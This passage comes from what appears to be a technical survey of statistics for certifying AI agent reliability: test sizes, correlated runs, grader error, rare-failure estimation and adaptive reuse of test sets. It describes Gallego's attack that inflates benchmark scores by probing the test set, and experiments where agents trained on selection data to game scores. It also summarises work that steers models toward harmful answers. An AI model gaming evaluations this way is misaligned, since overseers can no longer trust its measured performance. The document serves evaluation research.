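| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The developer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, since every result is the same. They have to estimate it from earlier tests of similar designs or assume a cautious value.

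Results from repeated runs of the same item are often strongly correlated. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models answered each prompt three times and failed 14.4% of the time on average. If every answer had independently had that chance of failing, about 63% of model-prompt pairs would have had no failures. In fact 81.7% had none, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors (the standard deviations of estimates) can more than triple when they allow for repeated sampling. In such a case the effective sample is less than a ninth of the number of runs.

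Some published results don't make clear what counted as a run. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of bad responses. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts, but not the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur also warns against counting each message from an expert attacker as a run, because a hundred messages amount to one attempt if the attacker adapts each one to the last reply.

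New items are therefore usually more informative than repeats, but repeats are useful when a determined user could ask the same thing thousands of times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it took only the most likely wording at each step. With 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

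The developer also needs to decide whether the result should apply only to the items in the test or to all tasks like them. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars, because a different draw of items would have given a different score. A claim about future refund requests concerns generalized accuracy, and repeating the same items, however many times, will not remove the uncertainty that comes from the draw.

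### Mistakes in the marking

An automatic grader makes large tests practical but adds errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to certify a failure rate when people have measured the grader's error rates on a smaller set. If the grader catches a share T of real failures and wrongly flags a share F of sound runs, it flags a share F + (T − F)α of all runs from a design with failure rate α. The developer compares the observed share of flagged runs with that figure minus a margin for chance in the test and uncertainty about T and F.

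At low failure rates, this margin can make a good design fail the test often. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound runs. It would then flag 2.88% of runs from a design that fails 1% of the time and 2% from a design that never fails, so the test must distinguish rates less than one percentage point apart. With 10,000 graded runs, and grader error rates estimated from 1,000 sound runs and 100 failures, the pass mark falls to about 2.1% of runs flagged. A design that never fails would then pass only about 59% of the time. If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the same design would almost always pass.

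If people had instead marked 1,000 runs of the new design themselves and found no failures, that would have supported a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. Feng and colleagues also find that an imperfect grader beats direct human marking only when it is accurate enough. Alternatively, people could recheck every run the grader flags, under a rule set before the test. This removes the false alarms, so the developer has to correct only for the failures the grader missed.

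A larger test helps little if the grader is the main source of uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges mark 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also concludes that adding items reduces the error from sampling items but not the error from the AI judge.

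### Dividing a budget between search and test

Every run used for the final test is unavailable to the search. Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs and 20 candidates, and wants to show that the chosen design has a higher success rate than the current one. The candidates' true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The result of a single run has a standard deviation of 40 points, as it would on a pass/fail task that the agent completes 80% of the time.

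If each candidate gets n search runs, the noise in its selection score has variance 1,600/n. The formula for the winner's average true value then gives a gain of 1.87 × 4 / √(4 + 1,600/n), where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws. The final test gets the remaining 10,000 − 20n runs, so its one-sided 95% margin is 1.64 × 40 / √(10,000 − 20n). The gain minus this margin is the improvement the developer can expect to demonstrate.

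| Search runs per candidate | Runs left for the test | Average true gain (points) | 95% margin (points) | Gain minus margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 1.67 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 4,000 | 2.44 | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| 450 | 1,000 | 2.72 | 2.08 | 0.64 |

Using 450 runs per candidate in the search finds the best design but leaves too little money to confirm that it is better. The best split between search and test uses about 290 runs per candidate, though anything from 200 to 350 comes within about a tenth of a point. The chance that the test shows any improvement is about 70% for the first row, just under 80% for the second and about 60% for the third.

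These figures assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, that every run costs the same, and that the developer knows roughly how much the candidates differ. They also assume that the average candidate is as good as the current design, whose success rate the developer already knows from long use. If the developer must measure the current design too, splitting the 4,000 test runs equally between the two designs doubles the margin to 2.08 points and reduces the demonstrable gain from 1.40 points to 0.36.

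Running both designs on the same tasks can recover most of this loss, because a hard task lowers both scores and its effect cancels out of the difference. With a correlation of 0.75 between the two designs' results, the margin returns to 1.04. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that paired comparisons can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones.

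A safety claim sets a minimum size for the test. To support a failure rate below 0.1% with one failure allowed, the developer needs 4,742 runs, which would leave 263 search runs for each candidate. That is close to the best split in this example, so the developer loses almost nothing by reserving runs for the safety test first.

Real tests are often much smaller. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that build up a library of written advice, and kept 100 tasks per software project for the final measurement. Under the paper's formula, a test of that size gives a margin of 4.8 points on the gain. The average gain was 14.9 points, but two of the 12 model-project pairs gained less than the margin. The number of tasks needed grows roughly with the variance divided by the square of the margin.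 Under the same assumptions, a margin of 2 points would take about 465 tasks and a margin of 1 point about 1,690.

Shorter tests can make the search faster. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes an analytics agent whose full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. Scores on 100 random questions differed from the full score by 2.9 points on average. Choosing each question based on earlier answers reduced the difference to 2.0 points. This method learns which questions are informative from earlier versions of the same agent, so it is well suited to comparing candidates. It is less suitable for the final test, because a new design may fail questions that every earlier version got right. Even the full test is only a sample of possible questions, so its score has a one-sided margin of error of about 2.9 points for an agent that passes 80% of such questions.

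### Failures too rare to observe

Some systems need failure rates far below anything in these tables. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, the software fails about once every 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Mathematical models that extrapolate from each repair to the next don't help much, because the last few faults are so rare. For one program in their data, finding the last fault that kept it from the target would take about 340,000 years.

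*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify expecting roughly another thousand, not a million. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognizes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate the reliability required.

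Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month in service, and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough for the one-in-a-billion target. Many AI agents are closer to this case than flight software is, because a developer can run many copies at once. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks takes about 3 million clean runs. At the pace of She and Lin's benchmark, that would take two years, or about a week with 100 copies running in parallel.

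But the developer would also need 3 million realistic tasks and a way to mark them, and She and Lin's benchmark has 519 questions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) foresaw this problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the test software and its marking could be trusted. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, and they rejected the common reading that their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit.

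A test can use fewer samples if failures are made more common. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. A harmful answer that the altered model gives one time in ten, and the original one time in 10,000, counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate failure rates around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, and it can miss a kind of failure that the alteration doesn't bring out, which would make the estimate too low.

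*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead predicts the worst risks in a large test from how the worst risks grow in a smaller one. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. That is accurate enough to help with planning, but too imprecise to decide whether a design passes.

### Adding evidence from the design

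The main reply to the classic argument is that testers usually know something before they start. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, accept that road tests alone would need an infeasible number of miles, and combine test results with prior knowledge of the vehicle's design. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is at most g, and assumes the worst about everything else.

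For a claim that the failure rate is at most b, the worst case is easy to describe. With probability θ the rate is exactly g, and otherwise it is just above b, where the design is bad but hardest to catch. After n clean runs, confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose the developer wants to claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and analysis of the design justifies 90% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%. Then 830 clean runs raise confidence in the claim to 95%, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary calculation. If the analysis justifies only 50% confidence, the developer needs 3,270 clean runs, which is more than under the ordinary calculation.

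*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly reports that the method can reduce testing to a feasible level if confidence is already high. For very rare failures, that prior confidence has to be extremely high. If both rates in the example are scaled down so that the claim is a failure rate of one in a million, an assessor with 90% prior confidence still needs 830,000 clean runs. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that an assessor who is confident of a million hours between failures after testing for a thousand must essentially have believed it at the start.

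The developer therefore has to justify the 90%. The selection score can't be taken at face value as evidence for it, since the search inflated that score. One possible justification is a good record for the procedure that produced the design. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, n successes in n attempts justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed, so eight successes give 90%. But each success would have to be an earlier design shown to fail at most once in 10,000 tasks, which takes about 30,000 clean runs per design. The developer would need about 240,000 runs to build the record, and it would shorten the new test by only about 2,200.

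Evidence from the structure of the design can require much less testing. The program around the refund agent could check every payment against the order record and block any that don't match, whatever the model outputs. Such a check may be only a few lines of ordinary code, which people can analyze thoroughly and keep fixed throughout the search. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Here, someone might have entered the order incorrectly, but the developer can examine how often order records are wrong without running the agent.

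Prior evidence also affects how much the assessor can learn from clean runs that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that even small departures from independence can change a conservative assessment significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more extreme case, in which the assessor has little prior evidence and can't rule out correlation between runs. Under some of the prior beliefs that the assessor can't rule out, a long clean record is what a system not quite good enough would produce. A fully cautious assessor must then become less confident as clean runs accumulate, so the paper advises gathering enough evidence about the system before testing begins.

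## How much search one test set can support

A developer with several final designs can run them all on the same fresh test and then choose among them, provided the pass mark is raised to account for the number of designs. The increase is small if every design was fixed before the test, but it grows much faster with the number of designs if the result for one influences the next.

### Finalists frozen before the test

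Suppose each of n independent test items gives a score between 0 and 1. For one frozen design, a standard result about averages called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the test score exceeds the true value by more than ε at no more than e^(−2nε²). With k finalists, the chance that at least one of them has an error this large is at most the sum of the separate chances, k·e^(−2nε²). Statisticians call this step the union bound. If the developer will accept a total risk of δ, setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin

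ε = √(ln(k/δ) / (2n)).

The developer subtracts this margin from each finalist's score to get a lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, all k lower bounds hold at once, so the bound holds for whichever finalist the developer picks, including the top scorer.

With 5,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.7 points out of 100 for one design, 3.1 for 1,000 designs and 4.1 for a million. It grows slowly because the number of designs enters the formula only as a logarithm. In the running example, an ordinary 95% bound held for the best of 1,000 designs only 19% of the time. The margin for 1,000 designs is enough to correct that kind of failure, though it is less than twice as wide as the margin for one. The winner's test score is still too high on average, but the wider margin allows for this error.

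Adding up the chances requires no assumption about how the finalists are related. Finalists built on the same model tend to fail on the same items, so the true risk is usually below δ. If 1,000 finalists were identical, the margin for a single design would be enough.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores, so when failures are rare it gives a much wider margin than an exact calculation. A design that fails on 1% of tasks has a 0.0043% chance of getting through 1,000 independent scenarios without a failure. A developer who allows no failures can therefore test about 1,150 frozen designs on the same 1,000 scenarios and keep the chance of passing any design that fails 1% of the time or more below 5%. Hoeffding's margin for that test would be 7 percentage points, which is too wide to support a claim about a 1% failure rate.

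One design needs 299 clean runs to support this claim. Every tenfold increase in the number of finalists adds about 229 scenarios, so a million finalists would need 1,673. All the designs can share the same scenarios, but each design must be run on every one, so testing 1,150 designs on 1,000 scenarios takes 1.15 million runs. The 5% refers to the chance of at least one false pass, not how many occur, so many bad designs may pass together if the 1,000 scenarios happen to leave out the hard cases.

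### When results guide the next candidate

Suppose the developer tests a candidate and uses the result to design the next one. The second design depends on the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. The developer can get around this by counting every candidate that the search could have produced, whether or not it did.

Gallego uses this argument to bound how far a reused test set can mislead. Imagine that after each test the proposer learns one bit, which is whether the candidate beat the best so far. The first candidate does not depend on the test at all. The proposer would follow it with one design after a yes and perhaps a different one after a no, so there are two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates, and so on. Drawn on paper, the possibilities form a tree. A search of ten rounds has 1,023 possible candidates, of which the developer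 will only ever see ten. But each of the 1,023 is a fixed design that does not depend on which items happen to be in the test set, so the union bound covers them as if they were frozen finalists. (A language model's proposals are partly random, but the argument still works if one imagines drawing the random numbers before the test.)

The feedback leakage is the total number of bits that reach the proposer. With b bits of leakage, the tree contains at most 2^(b+1) candidates, including the design the search started from. If scores have a range of R, the union bound gives a margin of

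r = R √(((b + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate in the search has a test score more than r above its true value. This holds whatever the proposer's strategy or intentions, because the formula depends only on how much the proposer could have learned.

A developer needs about 530 items to certify the scores from ten rounds to within a tenth of the score range at 95% confidence, if each round reveals one bit. Full numerical feedback can reveal far more. In Gallego's study of GPU programs, the test software reported three speeds per round, each stored as a 64-bit number. Ten rounds could therefore reveal 1,920 bits, and the same guarantee would take about 67,000 items. With only three measured configurations, the margin would be 1.33 times the entire score range even at one bit per round, so the formula gives no guarantee for those programs.

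The 64-bit figure is an upper limit, and most results contain less information. The total number of passes on 4,400 pass/fail items has 4,401 possible values, which is about 12 bits. If the developer reports only that total after each of the ten rounds, about 4,400 items are enough.

The margins below, in points out of 100, are for a test of 5,000 items at 95% confidence.

| Candidates tested | All frozen before the test | Each designed after one bit of feedback on every earlier one |
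|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 26 |

When all the designs are fixed before any are tested, the margin of error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of designs. When earlier test results guide the choice of later designs, it grows with the square root of the number of designs. This is because each bit of feedback doubles the number of paths the search could take, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of designs tested.

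### How a few bits can inflate a score

Gallego shows that the formula can't be improved by more than a constant factor if candidates can recognize which group a test item belongs to, so the figures in the second column aren't simply the result of an overly cautious formula. The proof constructs an attack, which is easier to follow using the refund agent as an example.

Suppose customers return 12 kinds of product, all equally common in real use, and the proposer can make the agent handle any kind better or worse by the same amount.

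1. The proposer sorts the 12 kinds into six pairs, such as shoes and hats.
2. For each pair, it builds a version of the agent that does better on shoes and worse on hats, and asks whether this version outscores the original. The answer reveals which of the two is more common in the test set.
3. The final version does better on the more common kind in every pair and worse on the other.

In real use the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the final version is no better than the original. It scores higher on the test because the test happens to include more of the products it does better on. With 48 test items, six one-bit answers raise the score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average, if the proposer can shift performance by half the score range. In Gallego's simulations the score rose by about 14 points. In general, an attack with m groups and n test items uses m/2 bits and inflates the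 score by at least (σ/8)√(m/n) on average, where σ is the size of the shift. This minimum grows with the square root of bits per item, as the upper bound does.

The attack assumes what Gallego calls richness, meaning that candidates can tell the groups apart, the groups are equally likely, and the proposer can move performance up or down on each group. Programs that can read their own settings satisfy this assumption easily, and a language-model agent can read everything in the task. The attack is unnatural because the proposer gives up quality on hats only to probe the test, while an ordinary developer would try to improve both groups.

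Richness fails if the recognizable property has so many possible values that each one is unlikely to occur. Gallego proves that a program then gains little if it can only name particular values, but programs can also sort values into ranges. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack using ranges inflated the score nearly 50 times as much as one naming single values.

A different attack needs no knowledge of the items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a competition in which entrants submit yes/no answers to n questions and see their scores. An entrant submits k sets of random answers, keeps those that score above half, and takes their majority vote on each question. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows as √(k/n). In a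 simulation where the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 answers, the majority vote did no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

### Answering fewer questions about the test set

Even if whoever runs the test adds a little noise to the answers, there is a limit to how many questions they can answer accurately. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) covers questions that each ask for the average of some property over the whole population. It shows that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm with n samples can give valid answers to roughly n³ such questions if each may depend on earlier answers. If the questioner fixes the questions in advance, the number that can be answered accurately can be exponential in n. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman,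 2014) lowered the limit for dependent questions to about n², which is close to what known algorithms achieve.

These results describe how the limit grows but don't give its value for a particular test set. The proofs also assume an adversarial questioner who knows the true distribution, which no developer does. The results still rule out a general-purpose solution, but two well-known methods avoid the limit by restricting what they answer.

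The reusable holdout comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). The developer has a training set to examine freely and a holdout set that only the test software can read. For each candidate, the software takes these steps:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, it reports the training average. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
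3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that barely depend on any one person's data. Here the answers barely depend on any one test item, so a developer who relies on them can't fit a design closely to particular items. The software can answer exponentially many questions in n, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points to this quadratic limit and proposes an alternative that handles a wider class of hypotheses.

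Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the reusable holdout on data with no real signal. They generated 10,000 random attributes for 20,000 cases, assigned yes/no labels at random, and split the cases equally between training and holdout. An analyst then kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy on an ordinary holdout was over 63%, although the true accuracy of any classifier on random labels is 50%. With the reusable holdout, the measured accuracy was close to 50%. When 20 of the attributes did carry a signal, the analyst using the reusable holdout still found a good classifier.

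The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use. To answer 1,000 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 1.7 million holdout items for each overfitted candidate in the budget. The method may work well with far fewer, as it did in the experiment, but a developer who uses 10,000 items can't cite the theorem as a guarantee.

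Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, adds no noise. It answers yes or no and limits how often the rarer answer can occur. This limit rules out most paths through the tree, because they contain too many of the rarer answers. The same counting can also help with a safety test that few candidates pass. With 1,000 scenarios and no failures allowed, the union bound covers about 1,150 possible candidates. That is enough for ten rounds if the search continues regardless of the results, 47 if it ends at the second pass, and far more if it ends at the first.

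The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for competition leaderboards, reports only clear improvements.

1. The leaderboard stores the entrant's best score so far.
2. When a new entry arrives, the software scores it on the hidden answers.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a fixed step, the software publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step, and stores it.
4. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant learns only that the new entry was not clearly better.

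With a step of 5 points, the Ladder's published score can improve only about 20 times. A list of when those improvements occurred and what scores they produced captures everything the entrant has learned, however many other entries failed. Blum and Hardt show that, for k entries and n test examples, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas an ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by √(k/n). They also show that no method can do better than √(log(k)/n), even for entries fixed in advance. The hardness results don't apply to the Ladder because it isn't designed to give an accurate score for every entry.

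The method is valuable because its guarantee weakens only slightly as the search gets much longer. Repeating the proof's counting for 5,000 items, with the best step, gives an error bound of about 20 points for 1,000 entries and 24 for a million. Even the 20-point bound is useless for certifying a safety claim.

Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its step size automatically. It publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. This test is lenient, and they describe its use as mainly heuristic. The method produced nearly the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard on 1,785 entries to a photo-quality competition run by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. The restriction therefore did the entrants little harm, but the result is weak evidence that the method prevents overfitting, because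 this competition had little overfitting to prevent.

Both versions assume that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the required number of items grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who runs 50 search agents in parallel and lets them share results has in effect opened 50 accounts.

### Reused benchmarks held up better than the theory suggests

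Two studies from 2019 found that machine-learning test sets can remain useful after years of reuse with full numerical feedback, even though worst-case theory predicts that such reuse should ruin them. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes both studies as background to its own experiments. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old items, later models would have lost their advantage on the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

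There are several possible explanations. Competing models often make the same predictions, so a thousand of them may amount to far fewer distinct candidates. An attack is also harder when each question has many possible answers. And Blum and Hardt observed that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. However, Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis of automated tuning, which found that overfitting to the selection set was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that tuning picked a setting worse than the default.

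Bertran and colleagues test another explanation, that successful designs are simple to describe. A short description can't contain much information about the test items. AI agents make this explanation testable because, unlike a human researcher, a fresh agent has no memory of the previous search.

They ran agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets. The tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, training an image generator, training a model of human preferences, and training a small language model. An agent called the explorer repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received its score on a selection set. The selection sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) for the language model.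 They measured each model's actual performance on a separate holdout set that no agent could see.

In the first experiment, the explorer saw full numerical scores, in some cases for several hundred rounds. Each time it set a new best, a second agent compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, got this prompt and the training data but none of the explorer's code, notes or scores. It wrote its own program and trained a model. Across the eight datasets, the explorers set 41 new bests, and in 38 cases the reproducer's score was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With the limit raised to 64 tokens, the count was also 38.

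Bertran and colleagues left the prompt blank on six of the datasets to test whether the reproducer could succeed through its general knowledge of machine learning alone. The reproducers then did about as well as the explorer's first attempt but never matched its later ones. In the language-model task, a strategy with about 30 unusual choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at 8.

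In the second experiment, the explorer was told after each round only whether the new model had beaten the best so far, as in a one-bit version of the Ladder. Its holdout results on all eight datasets matched or slightly exceeded those of the explorers that saw full scores, probably because the agents were choosing among quite different strategies and one bit is enough to detect a large difference.

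One-bit feedback also allows a formal guarantee for the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues fixed limits of 50 rounds and seven improvements in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 rounds, and the seventh improvement is one of at most that many candidates. With 5,000 examples, the union bound gives a margin of ±4.7 points. A sharper calculation for accuracies well above 50% cuts this margin by up to half. On the five classification tasks, the 95% margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between selection and holdout scores ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

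### Narrow feedback and direct access

In the third experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the agents overfit. They let the explorers read the selection examples and their labels, and told them that their sole objective was to maximize the score on those examples. For five of the eight tasks they also shrank the selection set, in one case to 200 images, and for two of those five they added wrong labels. The explorers soon began to train on the selection examples. Of the 102 new bests they set, 38 were overfitted, meaning the selection score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

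Fresh reproducers, now with prompts of up to 128 tokens, could not recover these gains. Bertran and colleagues flagged a case when the explorer's score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This rule caught all 38 overfitted cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. If the 38 cases were independent, catching all of them would imply a detection rate of at least 92% at 95% confidence. But they came from far fewer runs, so the uncertainty is greater.

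The same kind of agent thus searched harmlessly in one setting and overfitted badly in another. The main difference is how much information from the selection set could get into the design. An explorer that sees one number per round receives about a dozen bits per round, most of which don't affect its final choice of methods. An explorer that can read the images has access to all of their contents, about 120 million bits for 5,000 CIFAR images, and can put them directly into the model's weights by training on them. No bound based on the number of scores reported applies to that search, because the explorer also gets information from the images themselves. The instructions changed along with the access, so the study can't show how an agent with the same access and a neutral prompt would behave.

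This is a reason for AI developers to enforce the separation in software. In the ordinary runs, the explorer's workspace did not contain the selection examples, and the explorer could use them only through a program that returned a score. An agent may still have seen public test items during its original training. Bertran and colleagues found no sign that this had affected their results, but they acknowledge that only data collected after the model's training would settle the question.

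The results are less reassuring for safety tests than for benchmark scores. The holdout examples came from the same source as the selection examples, so the experiments could only detect fitting to particular items. Even a short prompt can be fitted to a condition that all the items share. For example, the special case for degree 2 in Gallego's study takes only a few words to describe, and a reproducer that followed that description would produce a program with the same flaw.

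The alarm is also too coarse for many safety claims, because a reproducer can fall short by almost 5% without setting it off. If an agent completes 99% of tasks safely, a 5% relative shortfall is about 5 percentage points, or five times its failure rate. The formal bound for reproduced models is no tighter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt and 5,000 examples, it gives a margin of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues explain that the formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas real prompts use a small stock of technical shorthand. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, so a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to release that model instead of the explorer's.

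### Sizing a reused panel for coding agents

A coding agent that keeps learning while in use may reuse the same test set for months. Li and colleagues calculate how large such a set must be for their agents, which collect advice in a library. Whenever an agent proposes new advice, the software runs the agent with and without it on a fixed panel of 50 tasks, and keeps the advice only if the success rate is at least 2 points higher with it. Later proposals can therefore depend on how earlier ones did on the same 50 tasks.

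The calculation again counts possible histories. A rejected proposal leaves the library unchanged, so a history only needs to record when the software accepted one. Over 60 decisions, the seventh accepted update is one of about 386 million possibilities. Li and colleagues apply the union bound to these, using an inequality that is tighter than Hoeffding's because the results vary little. Most tasks turn out the same way with or without the new advice, so the variance of the difference is only 0.025. The table gives the number of panel tasks needed to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no accepted update lowers the true success rate by more than a chosen amount.

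| Largest loss allowed per update | Up to 3 accepted updates | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 235 | 324 | 396 |
| 5 points | 142 | 195 | 239 |
| 10 points | 81 | 111 | 136 |

The actual panel of 50 tasks is smaller than any entry in the table. By the same formula, it guarantees only that none of seven accepted updates lowers performance by more than about 27 points. The table also assumes that every accepted update gained at least 5.8 points on the panel, which is the average of each run's smallest accepted gain, but the rule requires only 2 points. A developer who plans for 2-point gains needs about 480 tasks instead of 239 for a 5-point tolerance and seven updates. The number of decisions matters less. One run made 85 instead of the assumed 60, which would raise the number of tasks needed by about a tenth.

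The small panel was still useful as a filter. Without it, the agents' success rates ended an average of 6.1 percentage points below their peak, because bad advice accumulated. With it, the average drop was 1.5 points and the libraries were about a tenth of the size. In one series of runs with Claude on a single software project, the final success rate was 80% with no panel, 85% with a panel of 10 tasks, 92% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. Each panel size led to a different sequence of accepted updates, so a single series can't establish the best size.

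The number of tasks needed for the separate final test grows slowly with the number of saved versions of the library, because these versions are frozen when the software tests them. Measuring how far the final version has fallen below the best saved version, to within 5 points, takes 136 tasks with 4 saved versions and 179 with 16.

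## Trying again after a design fails its test

A developer whose design fails a fresh test will usually build another and want to test it too. Whether the developer can reuse the same test items depends on how much they learned from the failure.

### Reporting only "fail"

The correction for feedback depends on how many designs the search could have reached. If the test software returns only "pass" or "fail" and the developer stops at the first pass, every new design follows only failures, so the feedback can lead to only one design at each attempt. Ten attempts can therefore reach only ten designs, and the developer can treat them like ten finalists frozen in advance.

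For the claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, this means dividing the usual 5% risk by ten. A design that fails exactly 1% of the time may then have at most a 0.5% chance of passing, which requires ln 0.005 / ln 0.99, or 528, clean runs instead of 299. The required number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so 100 attempts require only 757. If the developer keeps searching after a pass, ten attempts could reach 1,023 designs, as in the earlier tree, so the test requires 988 clean runs.

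*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that applies this rule when it automatically tests each new version of a model. Suppose a team wants to check the accuracy of up to 32 versions to within 5 points, with a 0.01% risk of error. If the system stops at the first pass, the team needs 2,536 labeled items. If it reports every result and continues, the team needs 6,279. Using a new test set for every version would take about 81,000. When a version passes or the 32 attempts run out, the system alerts the team that it needs a new test set and releases the old one to the developers for building later versions.

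The saving depends on the developer learning only that the design failed. Suppose the software also reports which of five kinds of harm caused the first failure. Each failed test could then lead to five different next designs, so ten attempts could reach about 2.4 million designs, and the test would need 1,762 clean runs. An engineer who reads the transcripts of failed runs learns far more than the kind of harm.

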